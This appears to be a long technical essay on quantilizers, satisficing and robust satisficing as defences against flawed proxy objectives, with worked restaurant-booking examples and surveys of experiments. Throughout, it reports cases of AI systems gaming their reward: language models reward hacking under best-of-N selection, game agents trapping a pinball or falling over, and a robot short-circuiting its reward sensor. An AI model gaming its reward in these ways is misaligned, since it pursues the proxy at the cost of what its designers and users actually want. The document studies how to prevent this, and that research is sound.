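Always booking the restaurant with a score of 0.99 guarantees 0.99 − 5 = −4.01, slightly less than the maximizer does. Excluding the top 1% and drawing from the 90 restaurants with scores from 0.901 to 0.990 doesn't help either. The average score is 0.946 and the worst average hidden cost is 0.056, so the guarantee is 0.89. Taylor's assumption applies equally to high and low scores, so it gives the agent no reason to think the top 1% is especially dangerous. As one reply to the post points out, excluding the top scores can be the best policy if the proxy gets worse quickly near the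 top.

According to the same reply, a designer who knows how the proxy's errors are distributed can calculate the best percentile and should take the action at that percentile every time, though the best percentile can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about the error distribution. The advice to take the same action every time agrees with the earlier proof that an agent with a trusted prior gains nothing from randomizing.

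*When to use quantilization* observes that agents that score actions on both quality and normality also tend to settle on one fixed action. Such an agent might maximize U(a) + λ log γ(a), where λ is the weight on normality. In the city with equally popular restaurants, the second term is the same for all of them, so the agent books the top one and its guarantee is −4. Carey points out that the problem is worse for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Each exact angle has a base probability of zero, so a policy that always picks one angle has no guarantee.

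### The worst true objective

Taylor's problem is a minimax problem in which the possible states are true objectives. The agent chooses a policy p to achieve

max over p of min over V of Σₐ p(a) V(a),

where V can be any function that never exceeds the proxy and falls short of it by at most k on average under γ. There are infinitely many such functions, but the agent doesn't have to search through them, because the first step of the proof already identifies a worst one for any policy.

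The guarantee also holds if the proxy sometimes understates the true value, provided that k limits the average size of the errors in both directions. Understatements use up part of this limit and can only help the agent, so the worst-case objective contains none. This argument fails if understatements can offset overstatements in the average, because a small average error could then result from huge errors in both directions.

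We can check the result for the thousand restaurants as we did for the 40/60 draw, by finding a state in which no policy does better. Suppose the true value equals the score up to 0.9005 and stays at 0.9005 for every restaurant with a higher score. The top 100 restaurants have an average score of 0.9505, so their average hidden cost is 0.05. The other 900 have none, so the average over all 1,000 is 0.005, as the assumption allows. No restaurant is worth more than 0.9005, so no policy can guarantee more than the 0.9005 that the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees.

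The check also gives a general method for choosing q. Find the cutoff v at which

Σₐ γ(a) max{U(a) − v, 0} = k.

The best q is the share of base probability that scores above v, and the best guarantee is v. The agent finds v by lowering a cutoff until the average excess of scores over it equals k. This average is over the whole base distribution, and scores below the cutoff count as zero excess.

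Sometimes the agent can also decline to act. Suppose that staying at home is certain to be worth 0. If the app books a restaurant with probability α and otherwise does nothing, its guarantee is

α × [M(q) − k/q].

This is highest at α = 1 if the part in brackets is positive and at α = 0 if it is negative. The agent should therefore always act or never act, but if it acts, it should still randomize over which action to take.

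With this option, an app that can't randomize would choose staying at home, which guarantees 0, because each individual booking guarantees −4 or less. Randomizing then raises the best guarantee to 0.90 from 0 instead of from −4. It also lets the app tolerate more error. A single booking guarantees more than staying at home only if k is below 0.001, while the best quantilizer does so until k reaches about 0.5.

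### Choosing q

For the thousand restaurants, the best q is close to the square root of 2k. If k is 0.5 or more, the app should copy local people. If k is at most one in a million, it should book the top restaurant.

The best q also depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose instead that 50 of the restaurants score 1 and the other 950 score 0.5. With k = 0.005, the cutoff is 0.9 and the best q is 0.05, so the app draws only from the 50 that score 1. A smaller q would add risk without raising the average score, and a larger one would include restaurants that score 0.5. If all 1,000 restaurants had the same score, the app would gain nothing by departing from what local people do. As *When to use quantilization* explains, sampling from the top fraction beats imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than the rest.

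Demski and Garrabrant worry that designers will be tempted to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve even as the risk grows, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the city of a thousand restaurants, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the average score by 0.05 but lowers the guarantee by 4.9, so a designer who watches only the scores sees the improvement and misses the weaker guarantee.

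*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar parameter for language models, which sets how strongly outputs are selected by reward model score. As selection gets stronger, true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the *hacking threshold*, and having only one peak makes it practical to search for. The threshold is the best setting for one particular true reward, and finding it takes some information about that reward. The q with the best guarantee instead protects against every true objective that fits the assumption, so it will usually be more cautious than the actual objective requires.

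### Estimating k

The obvious way to estimate k is to sample actions from the base distribution, measure their true values, and average how much the proxy overstated them. This may be expensive, but it doesn't require trying the strange actions a maximizer would find.

It is difficult to estimate k because a few very rare actions can account for nearly all of the hidden cost. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved impossibility results for this sort of estimate in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) uses their approach in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* to show that, without some further restriction, no finite sample can give a useful upper confidence limit for the average of a non-negative quantity. However many harmless actions we have checked, an action rare enough to be missing from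 the sample could have a high enough cost to make k as large as we like.

Knowing the largest possible hidden cost makes it possible to put a limit on k. Suppose a company checks 3,000 of its engineers' past decisions and finds no hidden cost in any of them. It can be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 1,000 has a hidden cost. If no decision can have a hidden cost above 100, the company can say with the same confidence that k is below 0.1. To show that k is below 0.005, it would need about 60,000 checks without finding a hidden cost. If it doesn't know how large a hidden cost can be, more checks won't produce a limit on k.

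k can also be large when ordinary behaviour seems to work well on average. MIRI says that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value. In that case, large hidden costs in the base distribution may go along with equally large benefits. A quantilizer could increase the costs by a factor of up to 1/q without increasing the benefits.

If the estimate of k is wrong, the agent chooses the wrong q and the designer is mistaken about the guarantee. For a fixed q, the guarantee falls by 1/q for every unit by which the true k exceeds the estimate. The next table shows what happens in the city if the app assumes that k = 0.005 and therefore uses q = 0.1.

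| True k | Best q | Best guarantee | Guarantee at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.981 | 0.949 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.801 | 0.751 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.501 | −0.300 |

If k is 25 times smaller than the app's estimate, the guarantee is only 0.03 below the best available, but if k is 25 times larger, it is 0.80 below, and the traveller would have a better guarantee by staying home. A designer who is unsure about k should therefore choose a high estimate. Small errors matter little, though, since even if k is four times the estimate, the guarantee at q = 0.1 is only 0.05 below the best available.

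### Estimating the base distribution

The proof also assumes that the agent can sample from the base distribution. In practice, a designer has only a record of what some people did. Carey built quantilizers for three simple computer games by training a neural network to imitate the recordings of human play with the highest proxy scores. An existing dataset provided 380 recordings of a pinball game, so a 0.1-quantilizer had only 38 to learn from.

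Carey names two gaps between this procedure and the theorem. The recordings are only a sample of the base distribution, and the network only approximates the quantilizer. Pinball was the one game in which the proxy could not understate the true objective, so the theory offered a guarantee there. The true objective was the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The pinball quantilizers beat an agent trained to maximize the proxy, but they did somewhat worse than a network that imitated all the recordings. In a hopping-robot game, the network moved each joint by the average of its predicted movements. The proof doesn't cover this method because it makes a fixed choice instead of a random draw.

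Errors in imitation matter most when q is small. Suppose a model of human behaviour is very accurate but gives a total probability of 0.1% to actions that no human would take. If those actions have the highest proxy scores, a 0.1-quantilizer takes one of them 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer 10% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer every time. The theorem does not limit how bad they might be, because the limit on k comes from the behaviour of people who never took them. If the model instead gives no action more than m times its true base probability, the limit on the average hidden cost rises from k/q to mk/q.

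If a model can predict almost exactly what a person will do in a given situation, the quantilizer has little to choose from, because nearly all the base probability is on one action. Much of the variety in a learned base distribution may reflect the model's uncertainty about the person rather than the range of things the person might sensibly have done.

In a survey of open problems in AI safety, Taylor and colleagues (2016) say the main difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe to draw from and whose top 1% is still likely to solve the task. These requirements tend to conflict. Suppose a designer starts with ordinary behaviour and k = 0.005, then replaces 1% of it with bold plans that have an average hidden cost of 1. The base distribution's average hidden cost could now be as high as 0.015. If the bold plans all score higher than ordinary behaviour, a 0.01-quantilizer draws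 only bold plans, and its average hidden cost is 1.

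## Which kinds of proxy error favour which rule?

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers covers a proxy that overstates the value of some actions. A different rule may have a better guarantee if the proxy can also greatly understate values, or if the harm from any single action is bounded.

### The robust reward problem

Carey studies these possibilities in a model called the *robust reward problem*. It consists of a set of actions, a proxy, a distribution of human demonstrations (the base distribution) and a set of possible *implicit rewards*. An implicit reward is the part of the true objective that the proxy leaves out, or the hidden cost with its sign reversed. When it is positive, the action has a *hidden gain* and is better than its score. The agent picks a policy, which is then evaluated under the worst implicit reward for that policy whose average over the demonstrations is at least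 −k. This is the earlier limit on average hidden cost, except that hidden gains can now offset hidden costs.

The best policy depends on two more limits. Let C be the largest hidden cost any single action can have, and G the largest hidden gain. Taylor's case has G = 0 and no limit on C.

### Why possible gains weaken the guarantee

Suppose that G is above zero. If we add G to every hidden cost, none of them is negative, and their average under the base distribution is at most k + G. The density ratio of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q, so its own average is at most (k + G)/q. Subtracting G again gives the most that hidden cost can take from it on average:

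(k + G)/q − G = k/q + (1 − q)G/q.

In the city of a thousand restaurants, with k = 0.005, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90 when no restaurant can be better than its score (G = 0). If restaurants can be up to 0.1 better than their scores, that guarantee falls to about zero. In the worst case, one of the 100 restaurants the quantilizer chooses from is 104.9 worse than its score, and the other 999 in the city are each 0.1 better. Those gains offset most of the loss, so restaurants are still only 0.005 worse than their scores on average, but the quantilizer has a 1% chance of booking the bad one.

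A larger q helps. With G = 0.1, the best q is about 0.46 and guarantees 0.64. Once G reaches about 0.5, the best q is 1, so the app should copy local people.

If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. Suppose the overused action has a hidden loss of x divided by its base probability, and the underused one has a hidden gain of x divided by its own. The two cancel out on average under the base policy, but the other policy loses x times the difference between its two density ratios. For example, a policy that books one restaurant 1% more often than local people do, and another 1% less often, loses 0.02x, and x can be as large as we like.

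### Limited losses and unlimited gains

Now suppose that a restaurant may be far better than its score but at most C worse. The maximizer guarantees the top score minus C, and imitation guarantees the average score minus k. Carey's argument shows that no policy can guarantee more than the higher of these two figures.

To see why, consider the action with the policy's lowest density ratio, and let λ be that ratio. The policy is equivalent to copying the base distribution with probability λ and otherwise following a second policy that never takes this action. The proxy error can give this action an enormous hidden gain and every other action a hidden cost of C, so that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is exactly k. Copying is then worth the average score minus k, and the second policy is worth at most the top score minus C. The original policy is a mixture of the two, so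 it can't be worth more than the better one.

A quantilizer is the best choice here only if q = 1. The 0.1-quantilizer never books the bottom 900 restaurants, and one of those could be good enough to mask an overstatement of C at every restaurant in the top 100. In this city, the app should maximize if C is below about 0.50 and copy local people otherwise.

### A cap on hidden cost

The maximizer can also do better when there are no hidden gains. If each hidden cost is at most C, the maximizer guarantees 1 − C in the city. A quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most the smaller of k/q and C, so the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.9005 when C is 0.05 or more. The maximizer's guarantee is higher when C is below 0.0995.

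No third policy has a better guarantee than both. The earlier worst case lowered the value of every restaurant scoring above 0.9005 to that level, which means reducing the top restaurant's value by 0.0995. If the cap C allows that reduction, no policy can guarantee more than 0.9005. If C is smaller, the worst case can still lower every restaurant scoring above 1 − C to that level, so no policy can guarantee more than 1 − C, and the maximizer guarantees that much.

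The same reasoning covers limits on both sides. Let v(x) be the score at which the average excess of scores above it equals x. The best guarantee is then

max{v(k + G) + G, max U − C}.

A quantilizer achieves the first term and becomes plain imitation when G is large. The maximizer achieves the second term. The table applies this to the city, with k = 0.005 throughout.

| Possible errors | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Copy local people | Best rule |
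|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of any size, no gains | −4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Quantilizer |
| Costs up to 0.3, no gains | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Quantilizer |
| Costs up to 0.05, no gains | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Maximizer |
| Costs up to 0.3, gains of any size | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Maximizer |
| Costs up to 0.8, gains of any size | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Imitation |
| Costs and gains of any size | None | None | 0.50 | Imitation |

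Taylor's guarantee returns if k limits the average size of the errors instead of the net error, though k is then usually larger.

### When to avoid the highest scores

Leaving out the top scores doesn't help under Taylor's assumption, but it does help if the designer knows the errors are concentrated there. Suppose only scores above 0.99 can be fake. The app should then always book the restaurant that scores 0.99, which guarantees 0.99, and has no reason to randomize.

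Suppose instead that the designer knows nothing about the hidden costs of the ten restaurants that score above 0.99, but knows that the other 990 have an average hidden cost of at most 0.005. The best policy is to skip those ten and draw from the next hundred, which guarantees 0.89. An ordinary 0.1-quantilizer would book one of the top ten 10% of the time, so it would have no guarantee.

An extremely high score can be a worse sign than a moderate one, even if every action's error averages zero. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives an example in which each action's error is normally distributed around zero, but the standard deviation varies at random, so some actions have much noisier scores than others. An extremely high score is more likely to come from a noisy measurement than from an excellent action, so the expected true value peaks at a moderate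 score and then falls back towards the average.

Another of the team's examples shows that scores below the top can also be worth avoiding. In it, most errors are close to −1, 0 or 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 usually means a true value near 0.4, while a score of 0.6 usually means one near −0.4. As the score increases further, the expected true value rises again. An agent that knew these error distributions wouldn't need to randomize, but the team worries that a designer would get them wrong.

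For language models, some evidence suggests that proxy errors among the top-scoring responses are the main problem. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to reward models that can't reliably tell excellent responses from merely great ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* simulates a proxy that is wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Best-of-N eventually got worse as N grew, and from about N = 50, a rule with a well-chosen degree of optimization had a 10% higher expected true reward than best-of-N.

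A milder remedy is to make very high scores worth little more than high ones. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests rewards that rise quickly and then gradually level off. When a small language model was trained on the raw proxy, its proxy reward kept rising, but its win rate (how often people or judges preferred its answers to the starting model's) fell. Training on the levelled reward reduced this decline and gave the highest final win rate.

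### Setting q from measured error

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes measuring the proxy's error to decide how strongly to optimize. The designer tests the proxy on ordinary examples it didn't learn from and calculates an upper limit on its average error. The agent then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, given how much that error could grow as the policy departs from ordinary behaviour.

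If proxy error is measured as the average distance between the proxy and the true value, the resulting rule is a quantilizer. Gillen mainly uses a different measure, in which the proxy gives a probability distribution over each action's true value. The error is then the *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the proxy gave to the true value.

This measure can lead the agent to avoid the highest-scoring actions. Suppose one action has an estimate of 9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 3. If the true value is 5, the surprise is 800 above its minimum for the first action but only about 1.1 above it for the second. A bad true value for the second action therefore uses up very little of the allowed error, so an agent guarding against the worst case may do best to avoid that action despite its higher score.

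The limits designers can prove may be loose. Gillen cites a proven limit of about 16% on an image classifier's error, when the true error was estimated at 1.8%. In the city, a limit on k that is nine times too high would triple q from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower the actual guarantee from 0.90 to 0.83, a modest loss. Like any estimate of k, the measurement can still miss rare disasters.

### When good and harmful actions share the top fraction

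A quantilizer can also do badly because of where the harmful plans rank. Suppose 90% of the plans people would try score 0.5, another 9% score 0.8, and the last 1% score 1 but each do 2 units of hidden harm. The average hidden harm across all the plans is only 0.02.

| q | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
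| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

The quantilizer draws mostly harmful plans when q is small and mostly mediocre plans when q is large. Even the best q reaches only 0.62, while an agent that could recognize the good plans would get 0.8. Drawing instead from all the plans that score within 10% of the maximum would exclude the mediocre plans, but here it would leave only the harmful ones.

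If nearly every high-scoring plan is harmful, no choice of q will make the quantilizer both safe and useful. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) makes this point about tasks such as curing cancer, where most of the successful plans may be unsafe. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 cures the disease, and nine out of ten of those have a hidden cost of 10. The average hidden cost of all the plans is then 0.009. A 0.001-quantilizer picks a harmful plan 90% of the time, so its average hidden cost is 9. Taylor's limit of k/q is also 0.009/0.001 = 9, so the theorem is correct but doesn't help here. The designer needs a proxy that gives harmful plans lower scores.

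### Carey's experiments

Carey's 2019 experiments with recordings of human play used three games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. Carey set q to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01 and trained each network five times from different random starting points.

| Game | True objective | Proxy | Recordings | What the agent trained on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
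| Hopper | Stay upright and move forward | Forward lean | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Score | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the agents trained on the proxy in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

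Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, even though pinball was the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. One likely reason is that the top 1% contains about 38 recordings in Hopper but only four in pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. Leaning forward also correlated with good performance in the human Hopper data, so selecting on the proxy gave the network better play to imitate.

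These experiments are small and old by the standards of machine learning, and there is little other direct evidence. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), tested a quantilizing agent on a grid where one square reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The agent's reported reward was similar to that of a standard learning agent, but its true reward was much higher and more variable. *Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025) proposed testing quantilizers with modern reinforcement learning but contains no results. As of December 2024, *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, still described the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

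*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that penalizing departures from a base policy reduced reward hacking in four realistic settings, including language model training. Its agents don't sample from a top fraction of actions, as quantilizers do, so the result supports the general idea of staying close to trusted behaviour more than it supports quantilizers.

### Errors that matter during training

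In Carey's model, nature can exploit any error that the limits allow. In real training, which errors matter also depends on which outputs the training process reaches. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses *policy gradient* training, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. This method raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average, and each output influences an update in proportion to its current probability.

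As a result, errors on very improbable outputs have almost no effect at first. Shang and colleagues compare training on the proxy with training on the true objective when the two differ only on a set of rare outputs. In their simplified model, the two resulting policies differ by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs) up to time T if the initial probability of the rare outputs is at most

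2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error on those outputs and B is the length of the longest vector of features that the model uses to represent an output. With ε = 0.01 and B = Δ = 1, the rare outputs may have a total probability of about one in a million at T = 1, but only one in 24 billion at T = 2. A short training run can thus ignore errors that a maximizer would find, but this protection weakens very quickly as training continues.

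Some proxy errors can help training. If a model often gives a mediocre answer and seldom gives the best one, training can get stuck near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that scores the mediocre answer too low can then speed up progress towards the best one. In Carey's model, by contrast, understating an action's value never improves the guarantee. The training results assume a single prompt and exact gradients. However, Shang and colleagues found that measures of reward model quality based on their theory typically predicted a trained language model's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy did.

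### Which case fits a real task?

A cap on hidden harm is a realistic assumption for choices that are easy to reverse. A company picking a headline for its website loses little if the headline is bad, so it may as well use the one with the highest score. A designer can sometimes create a cap, for example by running a program on an isolated computer without access to customer data, as long as the isolation holds.

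Taylor's argument for quantilizing fits tasks where a disaster could be very large but an unexpected success could not. For example, code that passes all its tests may delete a database, but it is unlikely to be a thousand times more useful than the tests suggest. The argument also requires that doing somewhat better than people is enough, and that human behaviour avoids the disasters that the proxy omits. Carey concludes that quantilizing has useful guarantees only when the gains that the proxy misses are bounded, but may work in practice on a much wider range of tasks.

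Over long periods, even ordinary actions may have large hidden gains and losses. A taxi ride to the Anchor slightly changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom, and after many years the effects could be enormous. These *butterfly effects* are one way ordinary actions could have the very high or low values MIRI warns about.

Suppose half of the thousand restaurants have a hidden gain of 100 and the other half have a hidden cost of 100. The gains and costs cancel for an app that copies local people. But the top 100 restaurants could all be in the harmful half, so the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee falls by 100. Measuring the size of each error instead of the net error doesn't help, because k is then 100 and even copying local people has no useful guarantee.

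How much this matters depends on whether the distant effects are related to the scores. If they are independent, a restaurant in the top 100 is as likely as any other to be in the beneficial half, and the quantilizer's expected loss from butterfly effects is zero. A strict worst-case guarantee doesn't assume independence, but independence seems a reasonable assumption for an app that knows only review scores. It is a less safe assumption for an agent that can predict distant effects and whose proxy depends on them, because most of the actions in its top fraction could then come from the harmful half.

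## Does settling for good enough protect against a wrong objective?

A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution. A simpler way to restrain an agent is to let it accept any option whose score reaches a set threshold. This is a form of *mild optimization*, which means improving the proxy score while deliberately stopping short of its maximum.

### Simon's house seller

The economist Herbert Simon first formalized settling for good enough in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He describes someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this *aspiration level*. Simon soon named this behaviour *satisficing*. A *satisficer* is a rule that accepts any action whose score reaches a fixed threshold.

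Simon was concerned with limited computing power, not with wrong objectives. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of the next sixteen moves. In two test positions, Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines because he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best move.

According to Simon, a satisfactory outcome is certain once the search finds an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. That holds for the house seller, who wants money and can read the price on the offer, but not for a traveller who accepts any restaurant with a review score of 8, because the score may be fake.

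A satisficer also needs some way to choose when several options are acceptable:

- It can stop at the first acceptable option it finds, as the house seller does.
- It can take any acceptable option, with no rule about which. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, find this version in Simon's paper as well as the first.
- It can draw at random, giving every acceptable option the same probability.

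In the city of a thousand restaurants, a good-enough threshold wouldn't protect an app that always books the same place, because a restaurant that scores 0.9 could have a hidden cost of 5, just as the top one could.

Whether stopping at the first acceptable option protects the traveller depends on the order of the search. An agency that can buy reviews can probably also buy a place at the top of the listings. If the app shuffles the list first, stopping at the first acceptable restaurant is the same as picking an acceptable one at random. If it instead samples from local people's dinners until one meets the threshold, it is a quantilizer.

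The rule "take any acceptable option" is too vague to guarantee protection against a wrong objective. The highest-scoring option is also acceptable, so an agent that always maximizes the score follows the rule.

### A bound for random choice

Drawing at random from the acceptable options does give a guarantee if only a few of them are bad, as Everitt and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of situations, such as the squares of a grid. Each has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, which is the only one the agent sees. A situation is *corrupt* if the two differ. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

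Suppose that N situations have an observed reward of at least d, and that at most m of them are corrupt. At least N − m of them are then really worth d or more, and the others are worth at least 0. An agent that picks one of the N with equal probability therefore gets an expected true reward of at least

[(N − m) × d + m × 0] / N = d(1 − m/N).

With d = 0.8, N = 100 and m = 5, the guarantee is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The maximizer's guarantee is 0, because the situation with the highest observed reward may be corrupt and worth nothing. Any other fixed choice that could be corrupt, including the first acceptable situation on a known list, also has a guarantee of 0.

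If all 100 situations have an observed reward of exactly 0.8, no lottery among them has a better guarantee than choosing uniformly at random. With unequal probabilities, the five most likely situations would have a total probability above 5%, and those could be the corrupt ones.

A higher threshold raises d but usually lowers N. Suppose up to five of the thousand restaurants have fake scores, and no dinner is worth less than 0.

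| Threshold d | Restaurants accepted | d(1 − m/N) | Exact worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.990 | 11 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.930 | 71 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.901 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.800 | 201 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.500 | 501 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The formula is cautious because it counts every honest restaurant as worth only d. The last column uses the actual scores and assumes that the five highest are fake. Its best value, 0.90, matches the 0.1-quantilizer's earlier guarantee because this is the same problem with k = 0.005. Five scores, each too high by at most 1, add at most 0.005 to the average hidden cost of the thousand restaurants.

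Everitt and colleagues also derive a threshold for an agent that knows little about the rewards. They assume that, for every d, at most a fraction d of the situations have a reward below d. If c is the fraction of all situations that are corrupt, the best threshold under the formula is 1 − √c, and the guarantee is (1 − √c)². If one situation in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94.

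### What the bound assumes

The agent must be able to reach every situation and stay in the one it picks. The corruption must also be set before the draw, as in the example with the chef.

The limit on the number of corrupt situations is the most important assumption. Without it, every set of observations that fits a true reward of R also fits a true reward of 1 − R, so an agent that does well in one case does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that no policy can reduce the largest possible regret by more than half.

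An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of as its goal, can still do badly. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward under a prior. When the agent can't tell from the data which situations are corrupt, it usually settles on the one that looks best under its prior. In some environments that situation is corrupt, and the agent's average regret is then close to 1, the same as for an agent that maximizes the observed reward. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a Bayesian agent gains nothing by randomizing, because the regret here is for the worst environment, not an average under the prior.

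The designer also has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose an app finds 100 booking links with high scores, but 99 of them lead to the same fraudulent restaurant. Drawing a link at random sends the traveller there 99% of the time, while drawing a restaurant at random sends them there half the time. Everitt and colleagues use a similar example to show why *softmax*, a common method that gives better-scoring actions higher probabilities, has no comparable guarantee. The problem seems hard to avoid when the options are computer programs, since the same cheat can be written in thousands of slightly different ways.

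Their grid experiment gives a rough check of the theory. One corrupt square had a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Good squares were worth 0.9 and empty ones 0.1, so with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, only the good squares and the corrupt one were acceptable. The second column below shows what choosing among those squares with equal probability would give.

| Good squares | Even draw | Sampling agent, across the three thresholds | Standard learning agent |
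|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.01 |

The sampling agent did about as well as the even draw when there were two or four good squares. It did worse when there was only one, and at the highest threshold it got little more than the standard agent. The grid had only 25 squares and the agents ran for a million steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a large task.

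### Robust satisficing

Researchers in operations research use a threshold differently. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision maker to name an acceptable target and then look for the decision that holds up best against that target when the data turn out to be misleading. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, write the problem as

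minimize k ≥ 0 over decisions x, subject to E_P[h(x, ξ)] − τ ≤ k × D(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Here h is the cost of decision x when the uncertain quantity is ξ, τ is the target, or acceptable cost, and P̂ is the distribution seen in the data. D measures how far P is from P̂, usually by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The smallest workable k is the *fragility* of the decision, which is how fast its expected cost can rise above τ as P moves away from P̂. The target is commonly set a few per cent above the lowest cost achievable on the data.

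Suppose the traveller's data suggest a 20% chance that the Anchor bought its reviews and an 80% chance that the Bistro did. The Anchor is then worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 on average, and the traveller's target is 4.8. If the Anchor is in fact certain to be the fraud, it is worth 0, which is 4.8 short of the target, and the estimated probability was off by 0.8. The Anchor's fragility is the shortfall divided by that error, 4.8/0.8 = 6. The Bistro and the Canteen miss the target even if the data are right, so the Anchor is the only single booking that qualifies.

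A draw that picks the Anchor 60% of the time and the Bistro 40% of the time is worth 0.6 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 4.8 if the data are right. If the Anchor is certain to be the fraud, the draw is worth 2.4, so its fragility is 2.4/0.8 = 3, half of what it would be without randomizing.

Robust satisficing doesn't require randomness, because its solution is one fixed decision x. A lottery helps the traveller here for the same reason it does under the minimax rule.

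The target makes the method less cautious than the minimax rule. If the traveller asks for only 3, the Canteen meets the target whatever the probabilities, and its fragility is 0. With a higher target, the traveller accepts some fragility in exchange for a better result when the data are roughly right. The true expected loss is at most τ + k × D(P\*, P̂), where P\* is the true distribution, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the data get worse. By contrast, a method that guards against every distribution within a fixed distance of the data gives no guarantee beyond that distance.

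In numerical tests on investment portfolios and production planning, Long and colleagues found that robust satisficing did better on new data than ordinary optimization and so reduced the optimizer's curse. Li and colleagues found that its advantage over minimizing cost on the data was larger when samples were small or conditions had changed. Recent work mostly extends the method. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025) add errors in estimated parameters, and Ma, Long and Lu (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, apply it to a seller who is unsure how much buyers value a product. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) replaces the limit on the expected shortfall with a limit on the shortfall that actually occurs.

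The method assumes that h measures the right thing. It guards against wrong probabilities, but it covers a wrong objective only if the designer can list the possible objectives as values of ξ, as the traveller could with two suspects. It is also still a kind of optimization, since it searches for the decision with the lowest fragility. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether a satisficing norm is justified at all, when one could instead optimize in a way that accounts for robustness.

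### Meeting a target on average

An agent can also aim for a target instead of treating it as a minimum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design such agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Each agent's task is to bring the expected total of some measure into a given range. If the user asks for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each, for example, an eleventh piece is a failure.

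With a single measure, the agent first picks any action it likes. If that action's expected result is too high, the agent mixes it with a "counteracting" action whose result is too low, and the reverse if it is too low. Suppose the app aims for an average score of exactly 6 and freely picks the Anchor, which has a score of 9. The Canteen, with a 3, can serve as the counterweight. The probability of the Anchor must be

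p = (6 − 3) / (9 − 3) = ½.

Over several steps, the agent sets a target for what follows each action, choosing these targets so that they average out to the original one. With several measures, it needs more actions to balance the mixture. Dima and colleagues prove that if the agent's model of its environment is correct, the expected totals fall within the requested range whenever that is possible.

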